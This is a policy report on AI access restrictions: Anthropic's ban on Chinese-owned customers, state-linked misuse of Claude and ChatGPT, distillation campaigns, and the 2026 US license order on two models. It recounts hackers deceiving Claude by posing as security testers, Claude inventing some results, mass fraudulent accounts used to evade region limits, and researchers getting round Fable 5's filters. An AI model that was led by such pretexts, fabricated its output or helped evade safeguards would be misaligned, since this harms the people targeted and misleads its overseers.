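An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Anthropic had put its annualized revenue at more than $5 billion in August 2025, so the loss was probably a few percent of sales. The company could afford it, having just raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. According to The Decoder, the executive also acknowledged that some business would go to competitors.

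OpenAI had already blocked access from China in July 2024, though Semafor described Anthropic's move as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked for international firms in China for 15 years, told AFP more precisely that no major US AI company had previously imposed "a formal, public prohibition of this kind". He expected only a modest commercial effect at first, because American developers already faced barriers in China and the affected companies were choosing Chinese models.

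The Decoder doubted that the ban would matter much inside China until American developers could train models on a scale that Chinese hardware could not match. This seems right for companies content with Chinese models. But judging by the executive's figure, Chinese-controlled companies were spending a good deal on Claude even though Chinese models were available.

China's government responded mildly. Asked about the ban at a regular briefing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said he did not know the details but that China opposes "politicizing trade and sci-tech issues", according to CGTN's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*.

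### Objections and the defense

In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Shunyu Yao (2025) attributed about 40 percent of the decision to leave Anthropic to strong disagreement with its "anti-china statements", especially the recent use of the term "adversarial nation". Yao had joined in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and still recommended Anthropic as a place for physicists to start in AI. Yao now works at Google DeepMind.

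Yao objects to the wording, which Anthropic could have changed without weakening security. The ban depends on the list of supported regions, so it would work the same way without calling any nation adversarial. The phrase also describes a country of 1.4 billion people, some of whose citizens build Anthropic's models, when the argument is about its government.

Another researcher, Coxon, who left after four months in 2026, complained more broadly about attitudes at Anthropic. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pressing ahead with AI development. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI and was not discussing the ownership rule.

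A more practical objection is that the rule leaves no obvious way for a harmless subsidiary to qualify. Under the Affiliates Rule, a company could ask BIS for an exemption by arguing that it posed no significant risk of passing goods to its listed owner. The Justice Department allows many deals to go ahead if the American side keeps the sensitive data out of reach. Anthropic announced no comparable procedure, so a Chinese-owned Swedish carmaker with its own management and computer systems is treated the same as a new shell company set up by a Beijing laboratory.

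Anthropic's best defense is that a ban based only on location hardly restricts a company that can afford to register a subsidiary abroad. Any good reason to refuse a company in Shenzhen still applies when that company opens an office in Singapore. Exemptions would require Anthropic to judge how independent each subsidiary is, without a government's investigative powers or access to intelligence. The rule also depends on who owns a business, not on the nationality of its staff, so a Chinese citizen who works for a French company can use Claude there.

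The lost revenue is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere about security, but it is weaker than it looks because the ban also made it harder for future rivals to copy Anthropic's models. That protection may be worth more to the company than a few hundred million dollars. The ban was consistent with the existing position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that he had publicly called for technology sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released an advanced model that year.

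### Whether other developers followed

Cook predicted that the ban would raise the question of whether other companies should do the same. OpenAI has not done so in its published access rules. In 2026, its *Supported Countries and Territories* still defined access by location, and Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models to ByteDance. SpaceXSI's terms exclude nationals of certain countries, but would not exclude a Singapore company for having a Chinese parent.

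This is a problem for the de facto list claim. Lantern, the invented Singapore company, counts as adversary-controlled under Anthropic's rule but as an ordinary Singaporean customer under OpenAI's list. If access restrictions decide which states' programs count, then whether a program that buys through foreign subsidiaries counts depends on which developer it approaches.

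## State-linked users and Chinese-owned customers that still had access, 2024 to 2026

Country restrictions only work if a developer knows who its customers are, and many customers in excluded places have hidden who they are. Hackers, propagandists and weapons engineers in China, Russia and Iran have used American models by disguising their location, giving false identities or buying access from resellers. OpenAI and Google also sold openly to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies that the Pentagon associates with China's military.

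### Hackers, propagandists and police

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft closed the accounts of five state-backed hacking groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used the models for translation, research in public sources and help with code. OpenAI did not strictly enforce its country list until that July.

Stricter enforcement did not keep state-linked groups out. In mid-September 2025, the same month it announced its ownership rule, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on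 work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data, but it also invented some results, such as passwords that did not work.

Anthropic did not report any nuclear, chemical or biological weapons work in this campaign. The targets included chemical manufacturers, technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, but Anthropic did not say what the hackers wanted from them.

A year later, Anthropic published a much longer account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), of operations it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine, and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. Anthropic associated the group with Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Chinese police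 and security offices, or contractors apparently working for them, used Claude to write daily reports on dissidents and to profile Uyghurs, Tibetans and Hong Kong democrats. Iranian state bodies used it to plan propaganda and build surveillance tools.

Anthropic's account also includes governments outside the usual four. Anthropic linked one influence operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a country it serves. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghostwrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. A consultant probably based in Bamako used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. Mali is not on Anthropic's list of supported countries, though few would call it a US adversary. By the time Anthropic banned the consultant, the system was running on local computers with a local model,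 so the ban ended only the design work.

OpenAI has found similar propaganda work. In August 2026 it banned Russian accounts that had promoted pro-Russian narratives with AI-written posts and a fake index of national "sovereignty" (Paganini 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*). On October 8 it announced two more sets of bans in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

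The Russian operators in the October case ran a fake research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, and used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the evidence pointed to a successor of the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI did not identify who was behind the Iranian campaign. Both groups reached ChatGPT by disguising their location, and neither did any weapons research.

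### Weapons research by banned users

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains six cases of conventional weapons work: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and hoped to build a ballistic missile with a range above 2,000 kilometers. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. A researcher whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military institutions built software for deciding which air defenses to attack first, and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Some of the other actors had weaker ties to any government. The Russian engineers who designed a swarm of attack drones claimed state funding, but Anthropic judged them to be freelancers.

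The report has a section on biology, with five cases, but none on nuclear or chemical weapons. Anthropic believed no company had previously published this kind of evidence about its own platform.

- **Chikungunya.** Researchers sought a grant to make this mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Civilians were to do the work at a military research institute.
- **Bird flu.** A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how highly lethal avian influenza adapts to mammals.
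- **Orthopoxviruses.** A customer of a reseller drafted a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The proposed work would have weakened a virus by removing one of its defenses against the immune system.
- **Venoms.** A researcher in a state-supported program built a catalog of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones, with painkillers as the stated goal.
- **Other toxins.** A researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

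All of this research could serve medicine as well as weapons, and Anthropic did not say that any of the scientists intended harm. It did not name the countries or institutions, partly because doing so might endanger the scientists, so the public can't compare these five cases with any country list.

Anthropic's safeguards and its country list worked together in these cases. Its filters blocked the chikungunya request and limited the bird flu researcher to two of its weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help. The filters let the orthopoxvirus application through, and Claude Opus 5 wrote it in about an hour. They also let most of the toxin work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic banned the researchers in both toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions.

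The toxin cases are the best evidence so far for the de facto list claim. The safeguards did not stop the work, and Anthropic ended it on the formal ground that the users were outside its supported regions. A scientist doing the same research from a supported country would not have broken the region rule.

Anthropic also searched by country, reviewing 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not publish a list of the adversarial states. A search limited to such institutions would presumably have missed the well-known experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals that Dutch and American scientists published in 2012.

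Anthropic was troubled by these researchers because their work combined risky biology with military or state sponsorship and attempts at concealment. In the venom case, it also cited international compliance assessments that raised concerns about that location, that class of toxins and the use of AI for biological weapons. Its February 2026 Risk Report had relied on similar evidence. The country list made these researchers easier to ban, but it does not explain Anthropic's concern, since a student in an unsupported country who uses Claude for homework breaks the same rule.

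### What the counts leave out

Misuse reports cover only the people a developer caught. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Nobody knows how many similar users it missed. Anthropic chose the September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel of those it found.

Investigators probably also find more misuse in the countries where they look hardest. An account that appears to operate from China, Russia or Iran can trigger an identity check at Anthropic, while a similar account in a supported country may not. Partners in government and industry pass on leads, and American agencies spend more effort on Russian hackers than on Emirati ones. The four countries that dominate these reports run large hacking and propaganda programs, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern,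 but it makes the reports a poor basis for ranking governments.

Identifying state-linked users also depends partly on their carelessness. The Iranian propagandists disguised their connections and used foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. A more disciplined official would have been much harder to identify. Secret weapons programs have strong reasons to be disciplined, and some of their scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet bioweapons program that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

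For these reasons, the lack of a published nuclear or chemical case is only weak evidence that no state has used a frontier model for such work. Developers can also see only how their own products are used. The operators of the platform behind the chikungunya application used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic could not monitor those requests.

### Sales to Singapore subsidiaries

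In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both developers confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. All three parent companies were on the Pentagon's 1260H list.

The list takes its name from a section of a 2021 defense law that requires the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies operating in the United States. A company can qualify through ties to the Chinese military or contributions to China's defense industry, so the list includes firms whose main business is shopping or games. Its legal effects mostly concern the Pentagon's own purchasing, and it does not forbid American companies to sell to listed firms. The Pentagon added Alibaba only in June 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba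 has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling the designation "arbitrary and capricious".

The sales were legal for several reasons. The subsidiaries were Singaporean companies, and Singapore is on both developers' lists. US law restricted access to a few of the newest models but did not generally stop Chinese-owned firms from using American AI software. BIS had suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which also concerned a different list.

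OpenAI defended the sales, telling the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." It said it served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it could enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. Google said its terms forbid distillation but conceded that geographic limits alone cannot stop sophisticated users, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. Google also said its AI services were available in Hong Kong. Hong Kong is not on its API list, so Google was presumably referring to its cloud service for businesses.

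In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and reported the activity to the US government. It disclosed the suspension only after the Financial Times contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. The episode can support either side, because OpenAI's monitoring of a known customer eventually worked, but Alibaba may already have obtained much useful material.

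Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, argued that Chinese companies should not get the most advanced models wherever they log in. Anthropic's ownership rule already works this way, but the company acknowledged that the rule was hard to enforce. It announced measures against evasion a week before the Singapore story appeared.

In a 2026 report, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended treating remote access to controlled chips or to a model's abilities as equivalent to an export. It also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

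BIS's November 2026 rule on data centers does not restrict most sales of API access to Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad, because a subsidiary in Singapore that buys a model's outputs through an API is not renting chips. Members of Congress have asked Microsoft about its dealings with ByteDance.

### Distillation by Chinese developers

The largest known evasion of country restrictions has come from Chinese AI companies that wanted training data. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's reply) with Claude. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched Moonshot's activity to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

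In June, Freifeld reported on a letter in which Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic published higher figures and named seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
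| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, since Anthropic had more than half a year to learn what these campaigns look like. The figures also cover periods of different lengths, and the period for Alibaba overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two Alibaba counts could count some exchanges twice.

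OpenAI found that most of the distillation it detected seemed to come from China, with some from Russia, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Google found distillation campaigns from several countries, including one with more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning.

Some of the exchanges with Claude came from ordinary customers of Chinese companies. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who wanted an analysis of camera footage that tracked one person around Chengdu. DeepSeek did the same with requests from someone handling data for an agency tied to Russia's Ministry of Defense. These users reached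 Claude without trying to, although Anthropic refuses to serve them.

Distillation also matters for weapons because a developer's safeguards do not carry over to the copied model. Anthropic found in experiments that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. A weapons laboratory in an excluded country might get some of Claude's ability from a domestic model that has weaker filters and that Anthropic cannot monitor.

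Anthropic argued that the February campaigns strengthened the case for export controls on advanced chips. It said that much of the Chinese progress that had led people to think the controls were failing depended on copying American models, and that copying at scale also takes advanced chips. This argument is convenient for a company that supports chip controls, because both Chinese success and Chinese failure then count in the controls' favor. But the point about chips is sound, because training a model on the copied answers still takes a lot of computing power.

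### How much the restrictions achieve

A skeptic can make a strong case that the country lists are mostly symbolic. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese firms and users kept their access after developers tightened their controls. It described one reseller whose customers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two of China's leading universities. Popular offers of Claude access on a Chinese shopping site had 50,000 transactions at a fraction of Anthropic's official price, so the restrictions did not make access more expensive for these buyers. The low price probably reflects stolen accounts and credit cards, so Anthropic and its legitimate customers bear much of the cost.

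Bans often worked only briefly. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application regained access within days. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts.

Defenders of the restrictions can reply that covert access is worth less than lawful access. A reseller may read a customer's prompts, sell them to an AI company or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Access may also stop without warning, which makes it hard for a bank or a carmaker to build a product on it. Chinese-controlled companies that respect Anthropic's terms have presumably gone elsewhere. The restrictions also let a developer close an account without proving what the user intended, as the toxin cases show.

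There is some evidence that evading the restrictions takes money and effort. Alibaba needed more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Chinese developers have kept searching for new ways around Anthropic's defenses, which they would not need to do if access were easy. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to models with weaker safeguards. But Fable's safeguards stopped Zhipu, while country restrictions had not kept it from reaching the model.

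Anthropic's most restricted models also seem to have fared better. As of September 2026, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Only selected customers could use these models, so this is stronger evidence for vetting individual customers than for excluding countries.

OpenAI's defense of the Singapore sales suggests another drawback of excluding customers, which is that a developer may learn less about those who then hide their identities to get access. OpenAI knew it was serving companies linked to Alibaba and could cut them off, while Anthropic had to work out who was behind thousands of false identities. Anthropic evidently succeeded in many cases, but a developer can question a customer that buys openly, and that customer has a contract to lose.

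The restrictions are probably most effective against companies that want large-scale, dependable service and least effective against small weapons teams. A distillation campaign needs thousands of accounts and produces unusual traffic patterns, while a dozen virologists need perhaps a dozen accounts and ask much the same questions as other virologists. Fear of exposure may deter a secret program from using an American service it could access, but it can run a downloaded model on its own computers, as the Chinese air-defense researcher did while also using Claude.

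The country list is a weak barrier to small expert teams, and filters designed for novices do not replace it. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

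## The June 2026 US order barring all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government began requiring Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Anthropic's own country list already excluded customers in China and Russia, but the order also covered everyone else outside the United States, including people in allied countries such as Britain and Canada.

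### From release to reinstatement

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

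Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, quotes him as requiring a license for transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the order covered its own foreign employees and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

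The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for all users, including Americans. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, observed that the sign-up process does not ask for nationality and that users can easily disguise their location. Even a perfect location check would not have identified foreign nationals living in the US. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available in the US and abroad.

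Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. That Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a license. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter's terms, which exempted organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, probably because it had so few customers that the government could approve them by name.

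Lutnick lifted all the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). "Worldwide" again meant the places on Anthropic's supported-country list.

### How the order worked in law

The June 12 order was an is-informed letter, so it bound Anthropic from the moment it arrived and did not bind Anthropic's competitors.

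*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

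Suppose a German engineer with a work visa types a question into Fable 5 in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The government has to take four steps to conclude that Anthropic needs a license to let the model answer.

1. The model is an item that the EAR controls.
2. Letting someone use the model remotely releases that item to them.
3. A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, in this case to Germany.
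4. The letter requires a license for exports to every country, Germany included.

The third step is long-established law for controlled technology. The EAR normally does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so the order presumably would not have covered a colleague with a green card. The fourth step follows from the letter's wording. Mayer Brown considers the first two steps novel.

On the first step, the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify what Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary for. The firm believes this would be the first time the department has treated a model itself as controlled technology. The 2025 diffusion rule, which BIS was not enforcing, had covered only model weights.

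The second step conflicts with BIS's published opinions that remote use of software is generally not an export. Mayer Brown also points to the pending Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would hardly be needed if BIS already had it.

Mayer Brown offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with what these two models could produce for an attacker and made no claim over AI models in general. The broader reading would affect any American company whose cloud products help people find software flaws, and could also require licenses for foreign staff who maintain AI systems.

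### The countries in the military-intelligence provision

BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (section 744.22) names six countries. It also covers Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which together add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

| Country | How the section covers it | Military-intelligence bodies BIS names | On Anthropic's list, April 2026 |
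|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | By name | Main Intelligence Directorate of the General Staff | No |
| Cambodia | By name | General Department of Research and Intelligence | Yes |
| China | By name | Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department | No |
| Myanmar | By name, as Burma | Office of Chief of Military Security Affairs; Directorate of Signal | No |
| Russia | By name | Main Intelligence Directorate (GRU) | No |
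| Venezuela | By name | General Directorate of Military Counterintelligence | No |
| Cuba | Through Group E | Directorates of Military Intelligence and of Military Counterintelligence | No |
| Iran | Through Group E | Revolutionary Guard Intelligence Organization; Artesh Directorate for Intelligence | No |
| North Korea | Through Group E | Reconnaissance General Bureau | No |
| Syria | Through Group E | Military Intelligence Service | No |

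The named bodies are examples, and the section applies to any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of these countries' armed forces. It does not apply to civilian services, which BIS covers in a neighboring section. The provision Lutnick relied on therefore leaves out Russia's foreign intelligence service, a civilian agency, and with it some of the best-known state hackers, such as Midnight Blizzard.

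The ten countries do not match BIS's other lists. Iraq and Libya, for example, are in the arms-embargo group D:5 but not in section 744.22. In February 2026 BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 but deliberately kept it under the military-intelligence controls. Syria may soon leave section 744.22 for reasons that have little to do with its intelligence services. It is in Group E:1 because it was designated a state sponsor of terrorism, as Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Syria* explains. The State Department rescinded that designation on August 24, 2026, but BIS had not yet updated its rules to match, according to Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation*.

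The section concerns spying and military equipment, not a country's weapons of mass destruction. According to BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), Congress required the president in the 2018 act to control Americans' activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military-intelligence services. BIS wrote separate provisions for the weapons and for military intelligence.

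Before the press had reported the letter's text, an early legal commentary in Just Security guessed that the order relied on a different provision, which lets the Commerce Department require a license under the 2018 act for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The guess was reasonable, because BIS had regularly used that power in letters about chip sales to China. The provision would also have suited a worldwide restriction better, because BIS's 2009 cloud letter described the rule for chemical and biological weapons as applying to every country, not just a list of adversaries. However, the government's concern about Fable 5 was hacking rather than weapons of mass destruction.

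### A reason with countries, a scope without them

Anthropic already refused access to people in nine of the ten countries in section 744.22. If the government had limited its order to people in those ten countries, Anthropic would have had to cut off Cambodia and little else. An order limited to nationals of those countries would have gone somewhat further, since it would have covered a Chinese engineer in California or a Venezuelan student in Madrid.

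The actual order matched the stated risk badly in both directions.

| User | Part of the stated risk? | License needed under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military-intelligence officer posing as a customer in Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| American in Ohio who secretly passes answers to that officer | Yes | No |
| Canadian who works for an American software company | No | Yes |
| British official who tests models for safety | No | Yes |
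| American citizen living in Paris | No | Yes |

Lutnick's wording covered destinations as well as people, so even an American in Paris needed a license. Most accounts of a ban on "foreign nationals" leave this out. The order also covered Britain, whose government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release. Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, mocked the inclusion of Britain and contrasted it with the administration's willingness to export advanced AI chips to China.

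Section 744.22(b) provides a legal argument for the wide scope. It lets BIS act against a risk of "diversion", so an export to France could qualify if the French customer might pass the model on to the GRU. Chinese AI companies were reaching Claude through false accounts, which suggests that the worry was reasonable.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, the section allows BIS to require licenses for "specific exports", and a requirement covering every export of a product worldwide does not seem specific. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Second, the order was a poor way to find disguised users, because an officer who can pose as a Singaporean could also pose as an American. Anthropic could keep that officer out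 only by switching the model off for Americans as well.

Section 744.22's rules for license applications also make little sense for an order that covers all foreign nationals. BIS reviews applications under that section with a presumption of denial, a standard meant for suppliers of hostile military spies. If BIS had applied it to this order, an Ottawa hospital would have faced the same presumption as the GRU. The letter's other legal ground may have allowed more lenient treatment.

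BIS can write a narrower rule, as it did for data centers in November 2026. A comparable order for Fable 5, based on where a customer's parent company is headquartered, would have resembled Anthropic's ownership rule.

The episode is a serious problem for the claim that access restrictions serve as a de facto list of adversary weapons programs. If they did, the British and French nuclear programs would have been on that list for 18 days, which nobody believes. The order's stated reason, section 744.22, does name countries, but the government restricted access without regard to which countries it names. Relying on that section instead would also shift the decision from the access restriction to an export regulation about military intelligence, which BIS wrote before frontier models became a concern, and would still not produce a list of weapons programs.

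### What set off the order

According to the best-documented account of what triggered the order, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Reddie reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the finding.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its tests showed that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, Chinese military intelligence could already get the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it later got some support from the Commerce Department's Center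 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, according to Anthropic, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Officials may have worried more about a serious bypass in the future than about these particular flaws. Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's abilities behind a set of filters, and a minor way past the filters could be a sign that someone will find a major one. Anthropic says that probably no model can be made fully resistant. By June 12, however, testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

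There were also unconfirmed reports that people in China had gained access to the models. Such access would explain why Lutnick stressed foreign military intelligence, which has no particular link to a bypass found by researchers at an American company. But Anthropic's timeline of the episode mentions only the Amazon finding, and press accounts of the letter describe a risk of diversion, not an actual case.

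Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk. The R Street Institute thought it significant that the government imposed no similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could do the same things Fable 5 did when bypassed.

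Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's label, in two cases that were not about the June order. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On September 25 a divided appeals court found the Pentagon justified in excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

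Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, it should expect a government to believe it.

### The terms of release

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists these commitments from the letter of June 30.

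In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic conceded that this would happen more often than before to programmers doing harmless work. It also promised government testers a share of its computing power for joint research and earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security.

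None of these published commitments concerns nationality. Anthropic did not have to start checking passports, exclude more countries or search specifically for Chinese and Russian military users, though the duty to report malicious activity may reveal some. The government had described the danger as certain foreign services getting the models, but it settled for better filters and closer cooperation. This makes sense if its real concern was the safeguards, and the country list mattered mainly because export law requires a foreign danger before BIS can act.

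The controls could return. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to reimpose a license requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The firm finds no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and it notes that customers had no say at any stage. It advises companies to cover the sudden loss of a model in their contracts.

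Ten days before the June 12 letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for testing frontier models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Spencer Fane and the R Street Institute saw the letter as amounting to mandatory licensing. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted customers at the government's request, but is not reported to have received a similar letter.

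### Congress, BIS and the courts

On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked him to confirm the use of section 744.22(b) and to name every other authority, including sections 4817(b)(1) and 4813(a)(15) of title 50. Section 4813 sets out the Commerce secretary's general powers over exports. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, and whether other models with the same abilities, including ones anyone can download, remained unrestricted.

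Their most pointed legal question was whether Lutnick had followed the procedure in section 4817, which they wrote requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology to control.

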